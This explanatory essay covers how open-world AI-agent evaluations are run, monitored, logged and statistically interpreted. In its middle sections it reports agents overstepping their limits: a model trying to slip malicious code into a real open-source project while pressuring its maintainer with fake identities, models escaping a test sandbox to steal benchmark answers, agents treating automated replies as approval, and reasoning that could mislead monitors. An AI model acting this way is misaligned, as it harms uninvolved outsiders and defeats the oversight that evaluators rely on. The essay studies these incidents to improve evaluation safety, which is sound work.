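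That suspicion was too strong. Within days Cursor added instructions, and Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and his own site were legible but had misplaced icons and other obvious faults, and he called the result very impressive. None of these accounts makes clear whether people or agents repaired the code in the meantime. This matters because Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, presented the project as the work of agents "with no human help".

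Lin later explained that so many versions were broken because he had let the agents submit imperfect code and fix it soon afterwards. When he had required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt hundreds of agents. At the peak of about 1,000 changes an hour, 100 versions represent only six minutes of work. This method would be expected to produce a long series of broken versions, so such a series is weak evidence about whether the agents could produce a working browser.

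It does matter to anyone who downloads the code. Lin acknowledged this in his follow-up and suggested keeping a separate, clean version for release that an agent regularly repairs. He also said Cursor had never intended the browser for outside use. If Cursor had said so in the January post and linked to a version that compiled, critics could have tested its actual claim.

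## Live tests that affect outsiders, and when evaluators must stop them

In the trials above, people mostly intervened to help an agent or to improve its setup. Evaluators may also have to intervene to protect outsiders, because a live test can affect software maintainers, companies or email users who never agreed to take part.

A dry run only partly protects outsiders, because evaluators can rehearse only what they can simulate. CRUX's rehearsals, for example, left out Apple's reviewers.

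Some AI Village agents tried to send unsolicited emails, a mild example of how a live test can affect outsiders. One unwanted email does little harm, but nobody can take it back, and an agent can write hundreds before anyone checks.

### The British incident of July 2026

A much more serious case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a routine test in which agents had to solve a challenge in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs.

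AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the most that the models could do. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

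Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

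Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the Mythos 5 actions in nine of that model's 43 runs (21%). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is one of 35 runs (3%). But The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that AISI has not established that the two models worked under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Open internet access can let one run contaminate the next, which makes rates calculated from such runs less reliable.

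People outside AISI stopped the attack on the software project. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in a secure environment, and the maintainer refused to accept it. According to The Hacker News, the attempt went on for 34 hours. AISI learned of it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. A daily check, as in the app test, would have fallen within those 34 hours, but it would have helped only if someone had read what the agent was doing.

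AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. One cause was a mistake in the prompt that, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. A dry run might well have exposed this, and AISI now checks that the intended solution works. Some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the scope, though AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone.

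Willison found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI was running such a test without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. AISI largely concedes the point. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

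### What happened when researchers replayed the scenario

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI later replayed the attack in a simulation to find out what would have made Mythos 5 stop. During a long task, the scaffold periodically replaces the agent's full history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

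The researchers made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four edits on average, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

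The researchers then added a section banning attacks, and the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 31%. The ban might have worked better in the main instructions, where evaluators normally put such limits. Evaluators should still write explicit bans, since this one prevented most of the attacks, but they can't rely on bans to protect outsiders.

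Anthropic's own replays gave a similar result. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When the models held back, Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as failing to open an account.

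During live tests, people sometimes clear incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs by hand. With an agent like Mythos 5, these obstacles may be protecting outsiders, so people should find out what the agent intends to do next before they clear one.

### Closed tests that reached real systems

Turning off internet access does not always keep an agent away from outsiders. In July 2026, models running with reduced safeguards escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

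CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. The models were trying to cheat, and Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that they were trying to get the benchmark's answers. The containment failure was therefore also a measurement failure, because a score an agent gets with stolen answers does not reflect the skill being tested.

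Thubron writes that the activity lasted more than four days and also compromised accounts on four other services. The blogger thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the model was loose for over a week before OpenAI noticed, and that the test ran without meaningful supervision. On either account, people reacted far too slowly for a test of hacking ability.

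Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

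Anthropic took months to discover the fault. Someone could probably have found it in minutes during a dry run by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment.

### What each safeguard would have caught

The published accounts suggest how five common safeguards would have worked in three of these cases.

| Safeguard | AISI incident | AI Village emails | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
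| Rehearsal on a replica | Would probably have revealed the behaviour | Would probably have revealed it, with a dummy mail server | Uncertain, because the models exploited real infrastructure |
| Limited permissions | Would have blocked most of the actions | A cap on emails would have limited the damage | The models broke through the limits |
| Human approval before irreversible steps | Would have stopped the code before submission | Would have stopped the emails | Little use once the models had bypassed the controls |
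| Monitoring agent | Could have raised the alarm days earlier | Could have raised the alarm after a few emails | Could have shortened the incident |
| Authority to halt | Worked within an hour of the alert | Depends on someone noticing | Came after several days |

AISI's simulations reproduced the attack many times without exposing anyone to it, so a similar rehearsal on a replica before July would probably have warned the evaluators. But GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may act differently in a run that it treats as real. Good behaviour in a simulation can also reflect evaluation awareness, so it does not prove that a live run will be safe.

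Human approval works only if the agent cannot proceed without it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers tests from before the model's release. In these tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model often asked for permission to attack and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Evaluators therefore need software that blocks such actions until a person approves them. In the app test, a similar check on the review form might also have caught the invented phone number.

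A monitoring agent can watch continuously, but the agent under test may mislead it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the conduct in the AISI test immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a different Mythos 5 incident, in which Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behaviour. The model's reasoning had wrongly justified its actions, and the monitor might have accepted that justification. A monitor should therefore also check what the agent does, such as whether it is sending data to an address outside the test.

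Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends that organisations combine several safeguards rather than rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, giving it few permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and testing emergency shutdown procedures. A dry run is a good time to test a shutdown, because evaluators can stop the agent and check whether any subagent, account or scheduled job is still active.

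### When to stop, and what it costs

Evaluators should stop a run when the agent deceives an outsider, tries to enter a system the plan doesn't cover, or works around a control. They shouldn't wait for proof of harm, because the agent may do something irreversible while they investigate. They should also stop if the monitoring or logging fails, since nobody could then notice the other problems. In doubtful cases, such as a polite email to a stranger, they should pause the run and decide whether to continue.

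Evaluators should write these rules before the run and name the people who may halt it. Those who have spent weeks and thousands of dollars on a run may be tempted to let it continue to see how it ends, so a person on duty should be able to stop it without asking them.

Stopping a run early can leave its outcome unknown, and an open-world evaluation with only one run may then have no result. With more runs, the success rate becomes uncertain. Suppose evaluators make 20 runs, of which 8 succeed, 7 fail and 5 are stopped for safety reasons. The success rate is 40% (8 ÷ 20) if none of the stopped runs would have succeeded, and 65% (13 ÷ 20) if all of them would have. Excluding the stopped runs gives about 53% (8 ÷ 15), but this assumes that they were as likely to succeed as the others. The stopped agents may have been unusually persistent and capable, or they may have broken the rules because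 they were stuck.

How much evaluators lose by stopping a test depends on the claim they want to test. If they want to know whether an agent can do a task within its limits, an agent that breaks those limits has failed, and they can report that result. But if they want to know the most that the agent can do by any means, the stopped test doesn't give them an answer.

Tight limits can also prevent evaluators from seeing the ability they are testing. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools. A filter that allowed downloads from approved sites and blocked messages and uploads would have served that purpose and prevented most of the harm. But it would have made the test less like a real attack, in which an attacker can contact anyone. Evaluators who want to study such contact could set up a software project and recruit people who agree to play its maintainers.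 This would cost more than a simulation, but the agent would deal with real people.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations, after tightening its internet controls, introducing real-time monitoring and changing how it designs tests. AISI lost about two months of measurements to the pause. Evaluators can therefore lose far less evidence by ending a few suspicious runs early than by letting one serious incident happen.

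### Duties to outsiders and the law

Evaluators also have a duty to outsiders whom an agent has already reached. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the attacked project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its four incidents. In another case, OpenAI's agent entered an Australian health statistics portal, and OpenAI was slower to tell the government. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for both the access and the delay.

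Governments are working on rules for such reports. According to ASPI, Australia wants AI companies to tell the affected organisation and the country's signals intelligence agency about incidents. The Australian government hoped to introduce a bill before the end of 2026. Britain plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI wants to help develop best practice and does not seek to impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

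The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, has called for real-time oversight and said that detection after the fact "will not be enough". A duty to report incidents would not meet that demand, because it applies only once something has gone wrong.

The United States relies mainly on a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The accord covers internal risk controls and outside audits. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible safety risks.

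The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules, but it is unclear how far they apply to these tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports". According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

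The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An evaluation that deliberately sends an agent onto the open internet looks more like real-world testing than one whose agent escapes from a closed environment. OpenAI could argue that it had planned a laboratory test, but that argument is much weaker if the exemption depends on what the agent reached rather than on what the evaluators intended.

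## What agent logs can and cannot confirm

When people help an agent, the final result doesn't show which work the agent did alone. Live monitoring can catch harm as it happens, but readers need the log to work out afterward who did what.

### What a complete log holds

In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent received before it acted, such as the task, the rules and the list of tools. They may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer, so establishing exactly what the agent saw can take some work. The execution section records the model's reasoning, its actions and their results, including error messages. The outputs are the submitted work, the reason the run ended, and the grader's criteria and decision. Grading belongs in the log because a faulty grader can make a good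 run look like a failure.

A gap in any of these parts can mislead a reader. Without the full instructions, a reader can't tell whether an agent that took a shortcut broke a rule. Error messages also belong in the log because they can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, in which error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that this had revealed the test.

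The log of an assisted run also needs an entry for every human action, with the time, reason and content that Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording. The log usually captures chat messages to the agent automatically. But if a person restarts a server or approves a login on a phone, the log may contain only a failed step followed by a successful one, and a reader would naturally credit the agent with the fix.

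The time of the entry lets a reader check what the agent already knew. The reason shows why the evaluators considered the help unavoidable or avoidable. The entry also needs to describe the help itself, because "helped with the login" could mean pressing a button or explaining the whole solution. If help is repeated, each instance needs its own entry. In the second CRUX test, one software patch led to 19 restarts, and readers would need a dated entry for each restart to see what the agent was working on when it lost its context.

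### An invented intervention record

Suppose an agent has to set up an online booking page for a village hall. On the third day a person steps in, and the evaluators write this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 3, 14:10 to 14:16 |
| Situation | Four test bookings produced no confirmation email |
| Request | At 14:05 the agent asked for someone to confirm its sender address with the email service |
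| Reason for helping | Only the account owner can confirm the address |
| What the person did | Confirmed the address and wrote: "Done. Your calendar also shows every booking an hour early." |
| What the agent did next | Received the test emails at 14:20 and corrected the calendar at 14:31 |
| Evaluators' verdict | Unavoidable |

To decide who solved the problem, a reader compares the log before 14:10 with the log after 14:16. Suppose the agent read an error message about the sender address at 13:42 and noted at 13:50 that only the owner could confirm the address. In that case, the agent found the cause of the missing emails, and the right verdict on the manual fix is "unavoidable", because the person only took the step that the service reserves for the owner.

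The calendar should be judged separately. If the agent marked it as tested at 13:20 and never mentioned wrong times before the person did, then the person found the fault and the agent only repaired it. The reader should count that as a second, avoidable intervention. If the agent had instead written at 13:55 that bookings appeared an hour early and that it would fix them after the emails, the person's remark would have told it nothing new, and the agent would deserve credit for both repairs.

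The log can't show whether the agent would have found the calendar fault later, because the remark removed the agent's chance to find it. If the evaluators had recorded only "helped with email", readers could not have discovered the second intervention.

### From a question to a tested search

Analysts search long logs with scanners. A scanner may be a simple word search or a language model that reads the log and looks for a behaviour that the analysts have described. Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps for this work and illustrate them with the hacking puzzles on which agents scored unexpectedly low:

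1. Define the purpose. They wanted to know whether anything had made the scores invalid.
2. Organise the logs. They removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that each model had the same number of attempts. In an assisted run, an incomplete attempt may be important evidence, so analysts should be slower to discard it.
3. Read some logs by hand. Good candidates include runs that hit a limit and successes with suspiciously few steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refused in many different ways.
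4. Turn the general question into signs that a scanner can detect. Here the signs were open refusals and attempts to avoid the task.
5. Build the scanner. A language model sorted each log into one of four classes: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. In early trials it sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the log, so the researchers clarified its instructions.
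6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance to rerun tasks that the agent refused or to test whether refusals predict failure.

In the sixth step, the scanner gave 99.0% of 400 logs the same label as a researcher did. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998, where 1 means that it found every refusal and raised no false alarms. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so the scanner may score lower on other behaviours. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced these results.

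After reviewing these results, the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call a puzzle unsolvable. They then compared the scanner with the same labels again. This second comparison was not an independent test, because the labels had helped shape the new definition. Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts to validate a scanner on logs they haven't used to refine it.

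The purpose of a log analysis determines which errors matter. If analysts want to know whether an agent ever deleted a database, they can check false alarms quickly by hand, so the scanner should flag anything suspicious. If they want to estimate how a behaviour affects success, false alarms and missed cases can both distort the answer. They should also compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs, for example, does not inflate the score.

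### What the method found in an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark whose faulty tasks had made agents look much less reliable than they were. Using logs from 13 agents on 50 tasks, they first looked for tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time or stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Either pattern suggests a fault in the task.

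GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the official answer, and judged whether each failure was the agent's fault. The researchers checked every task by hand and found 25 faulty ones. Of these, nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks on which an agent could succeed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the share on the removed tasks was 1.6%. Removing tasks that agents almost always fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the new figure depends on the researchers' judgement that the tasks, and not the agents, were at fault.

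The logs also showed a difference between two agents with roughly equal reliability scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How often automated readers are wrong

The airline study also measured the errors of the models that read the logs. It compared their lists of faulty tasks, and an earlier list that researchers at Amazon had made by hand, with the team's own list of 25:

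| Reader | Tasks flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Faulty tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Amazon's researchers | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

GPT-5 found 92% of the faults (recall), but only 66% of its flags were correct (precision). Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, with 96% recall and 73% precision.

The true recall may be lower. The team made its final list after the models had flagged their candidates, so a fault that both the models and the team overlooked would not count as missed. The human reference is also uncertain, since the two groups of researchers disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

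Precision falls further when the behaviour is rare. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, or 48%. If only five of the 50 tasks had been faulty, the same error rates would have produced about

0.92 × 5 = 4.6 correct flags and 0.48 × 45 = 21.6 false alarms.

Only about 18% of the flags would then have been correct. A scanner that works well when half the cases are positive may therefore be nearly useless for a rare event unless a person checks each flag.

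### Transect and the course of a long run

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow a run too long to read in full. They built it partly because automated analysis gives analysts so much freedom. One analyst may label single actions while another labels whole phases of work, and they may use different categories and different models to read the log. These choices may all be defensible and still lead to different findings.

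An analyst describes the task and defines the categories of work. Transect then arranges the run on a timeline numbered by the model's outputs. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens used, messages from people and the points at which the scaffold compressed the agent's history. Others use language models to classify what the agent was doing. The report links each label to the passage it is based on, so a reviewer can check the evidence.

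The researchers demonstrated the tool on one attempt at the TabPFN question from the second CRUX test. That attempt used Claude Opus 4.7, so its figures don't describe the published main runs, which used Opus 4.8. The agent launched 79 subagents, which generated 89% of the attempt's nearly 13 million tokens. A human operator sent 57 messages, mostly during technical work and often to provide permissions, resources or credentials.

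Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 labelled "reflecting". Reviewing and writing the paper used about three quarters of the tokens counted in the analysis, while developing possible solutions used about 0.15%. The researchers could not confirm 18 of the paper's 46 references in three publication databases, compared with four of 69 in the human authors' paper. Reviewers can use missing matches to decide which references to check, but a missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

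These results fit the CRUX team's view that agents explore too few ideas, but the labels are weak evidence for it. Each output received only one main label, so an idea that came up during debugging would probably have counted as debugging. Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times and gave the same label all five times for 81.7% of them. This measures consistency, and a consistent model can repeat the same mistake. Opus 4.7 was also judging a run by the same model, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the labels with human ones or test whether the tool saves reviewers time.

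For assisted runs, Transect's most useful feature is that it shows human messages beside the agent's work. A new phase of work began within three steps of 18 of the 57 messages, but this doesn't show that the messages changed the agent's course, because the analysis divided the 580 outputs into 129 phases, or one every four or five outputs on average. Transect finds only the human actions that the log identifies as human, so it would miss an unrecorded server restart.

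### What a search can miss

At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 10,000 hours to read a log of 200 million tokens. The CRUX team spent more than a hundred hours on its second test, which would be enough time to read about 1% of such a log.

Language models can read an entire agent log, but they tend to miss details in the middle of long texts. Analysts can split the log into shorter passages, though a model that reads one passage at a time can't detect when the agent contradicts something it wrote two days earlier.

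Nobody knows the recall of such a search, because measuring it would require a complete list of what there was to find. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the passages that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a person checks 300 of a log's 100,000 unflagged passages at random and finds nothing. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of the unflagged passages contain a missed case, but that could still be up to 1,000 passages. The CRUX team found the invented phone number in its logs, but similar inventions could remain there unnoticed.

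Logs may lack some of the evidence. Chen and colleagues note that leading developers now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw text. In the village hall example, a summary might omit the agent's 13:50 note about the sender address. The only evidence that the agent had found the cause would then be its request at 14:05. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking the agent to keep a written work log and by relying on its actions where possible.

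Analysts may also find what they expect. In their report on the research agents, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their views. Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon, and a report that AI agents failed at research fits that position. Their co-authors interpreted some of the same failures differently. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the people who label logs should not know the scanner's answers or the result the researchers hope for. An "other" category also helps because it lets a scanner report behaviour the analysts did not anticipate.

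### Checking an analysis and repeating a run

When evaluators release their logs, outsiders can count the interventions again, check the order of events and search for behaviour that the first analysts missed. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of checking "replicability", a word that other fields often use for repeating a study with new data.

An outsider can check a Transect analysis by loading the stored labels and rebuilding the tables without calling a language model, which tests the calculations but not the labels. Running the models again tests whether they give the same labels. The software may reuse saved answers, which would make the labels look perfectly stable, so the analyst has to start this test with no saved answers.

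Evaluators can't always release their full logs. The CRUX team withheld the detailed logs of its TabPFN run because the human authors' paper was not yet public, so outsiders could not check what happened around the run's 14 restarts. Logs may also contain secrets. In one of the research runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. The Transect researchers had access to unpublished material, but their analysis was not an outside check because several of them had also worked on the second CRUX test.

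Even a complete public log does not make a run reproducible. A model given the same instructions may make a different first choice, which can change everything after it. Websites and platform rules also change, and a person who steps in may give a better or worse hint than the first helper did. An outsider may be able to work out from the app test's log how the agent lost track of its login details, but finding out how often agents do this would take more runs.

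## How much a few assisted runs can prove

A complete log can settle what happened in a run, but a single run supports some conclusions much better than others. "The agent can do this once with help", "the agent does this reliably" and "the agent does this alone" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. The CRUX app test supports only one of them:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the app test provides |
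|---|---|---|
| Can do it once with help | One genuine success and a full account of the help | Enough, since Apple published the app and the team described all five interventions |
| Does it reliably | Many comparable runs, with every failure counted | One success in one run |
| Does it alone | Runs in which nobody helps | Nothing, and Apple's rules make such a run impossible |

One successful run can prove that an agent is able to do something, without statistics, if the evaluators show that the success was genuine and that a helper didn't do the essential part. Establishing reliability takes many more runs, and an agent may become reliable only long after it first succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which agents' reliability improved far more slowly than their average accuracy.

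### What the number of runs allows

If an agent succeeds in its only run, its true success rate could still be low. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on that rate is only 5%, because an agent with a lower rate would succeed in a single run less than 5% of the time.

Failures give an upper bound in the same way. If the success rate is *p*, two failures in a row have a probability of (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

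*p* = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78,

so an agent that failed twice could still have a success rate of up to 78%. The bounds narrow slowly as evaluators add runs:

| Runs, all with the same outcome | If all succeed, the rate is at least | If all fail, the rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |

To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, evaluators need 29 successes in a row. Those runs would cost about $29,000 at the app test's price and $580,000 at the C compiler's.

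These bounds assume the runs are independent and comparable. The AISI runs were not independent, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Runs are not comparable if the evaluators change the model, scaffold or task between them. The second CRUX test had five runs and produced no acceptable paper, which would put the success rate below 45% if the runs were comparable. But they used two models and several reasoning settings on two questions, so the figure doesn't describe any one setup.

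Even the two main runs dealt with different questions, so the 78% bound applies to them only if those questions are a fair sample of some larger group. Kirgis and colleagues can still draw a stronger conclusion than the bound alone supports, because the human reviewers scored both papers far below acceptance and both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. Two near misses would have produced the same number of failures but a much more hopeful picture. The stronger conclusion depends on people's judgement of the papers and logs, which can't be checked by calculating the bound.

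The number of attempts matters most when evaluators report a success. If an agent's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts will produce at least one success with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Suppose one of the ten attempts succeeds and the evaluators publish only that one. Readers will calculate a lower bound of 5% on the success rate, but the bound is 0.5% when the nine failures are included. Evaluators therefore have to report failed attempts and discarded dry runs. The same distortion occurs if ten teams each try once and only the successful team publishes, even though no team has hidden anything.

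Dry runs complicate the count because evaluators usually change the setup after them. Suppose three dry runs fail, the evaluators make a repair after each, and the fourth attempt succeeds. The last repair may have solved the problem, or the agent may have been lucky. Evaluators can check by running the final setup again unchanged. If the repairs did nothing and the true success rate is still 10%, the repeat will probably fail. The app test's dry runs don't belong in such a count because the team stopped them before submission.

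Some claims depend on how many attempts are allowed. A spammer, for instance, can try many times and needs only some successes. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting it, or the success rate per dollar, alongside a best-case result where possible. *Lecture 12*, on evaluating frontier models, warns against estimating a success rate from a few runs and plugging it into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, because the resulting estimate is biased.

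The better method takes all *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded, and calculates how often a random selection of *k* runs would include a success. With two successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, 56 of the 120 possible selections contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53, whereas the simpler formula gives 0.49. The method requires at least *k* runs, so an evaluator with a single run can't use it to estimate what several attempts would achieve.

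### Why help counts differently for success and failure

An agent that succeeds with help might have failed without it, so its success is weaker evidence that it can do the task alone. If it fails even with help, the evidence of failure is stronger, because the agent would presumably have done no better by itself. In the second CRUX test, for example, the agents got an extra day. They could have left their five-day drafts unchanged, so the additional time could hardly have hurt them.

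This reasoning fails if the help made the agent perform worse. The patch for OpenClaw's crashes is a difficult case, because every restart erased the context the agent had built up. With the patch, the agents were better off than if the crashes had continued, but worse off than in a scaffold that never crashed. Their failure is therefore strong evidence about Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw as it was at the time, but weaker evidence about what the model could do in a reliable scaffold.

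Other kinds of help can also do harm. A hint may point the agent to a method that doesn't work, and an agent that expects help may give up sooner. Rewriting text for readability may turn a careful statement into a false one.

Evaluators could measure the effect of an intervention by copying the agent's state just before it, then continuing one copy with the help and the other without it. In the app test, this might have shown whether the agent would eventually have found its login details on its own. Two copies can't safely share a live account, so the method works best in dry runs or for problems on the agent's own computer.

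### Experiments that vary the help

Kapoor and colleagues found in their survey that human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist and survey co-author, described the only trial with both guided and unguided runs in *Can You Train a Computer?* (March 2026).

Papailiopoulos wanted a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to work as a simple computer. It had to run programs in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to another part of the program if the result is zero or less. Each pass through the network had to carry out one instruction. The agents could train the network or set its weights by hand, but they could not write the instruction's logic in ordinary code. The network needed 99% accuracy on each of four groups of tests to pass.

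Claude Code and Codex received the same prompt, and both failed to train a working network. Codex then added ordinary code that looked up the numbers, rounded results and decided when to jump. Its system passed the tests, but much of the computation took place outside the transformer. Claude Code set the weights by hand, which was allowed, but also replaced parts of the network with ordinary arithmetic. When Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer, Claude Code answered that it wasn't and built a proper one, which passed. This success depended on his question, and the network had still not been trained.

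Papailiopoulos then stepped in much more often, sending 26 messages to Codex and 22 to Claude Code. He mostly encouraged Codex, for example to try a bigger model and not to quit. He twice stopped Claude Code from breaking the rules, and he suggested splitting each number into bytes, which reduced the network's vocabulary from about 65,000 symbols to 256. He considers the byte split arguably the most important reason for the eventual success.

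The network that Claude Code trained was over 99.5% accurate on about 800 tests with programs that were not in its training data, including division and square roots. Codex produced 27 versions over about 36 hours, kept using forbidden code and missed the 99% threshold.

The trial is weak evidence about how much the guidance contributed. Papailiopoulos calls the comparison between the agents confounded. Codex worked with numbers of up to about eight million, while Claude Code used numbers between −128 and 127 and a small memory modelled on a computer from 1948, so some of the help had made the task easier. The trial also had only four attempts, one per agent in each round. If guidance made no difference and exactly one attempt was going to succeed, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the closely guided one.

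The messages show that a count of interventions can mislead, because Codex received more messages but less useful help. The success supports the claim that a researcher and Claude Code can train such a network together. Papailiopoulos supplied some of the decisive ideas, and the agent did all the engineering on a problem that one of his students had failed to solve.

Other experiments found large effects. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on a set of hard workplace tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.83 when researchers added hints about strategy. The hint writers knew how to solve the tasks, so the increase suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding a strategy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current agents may gain less from such hints.

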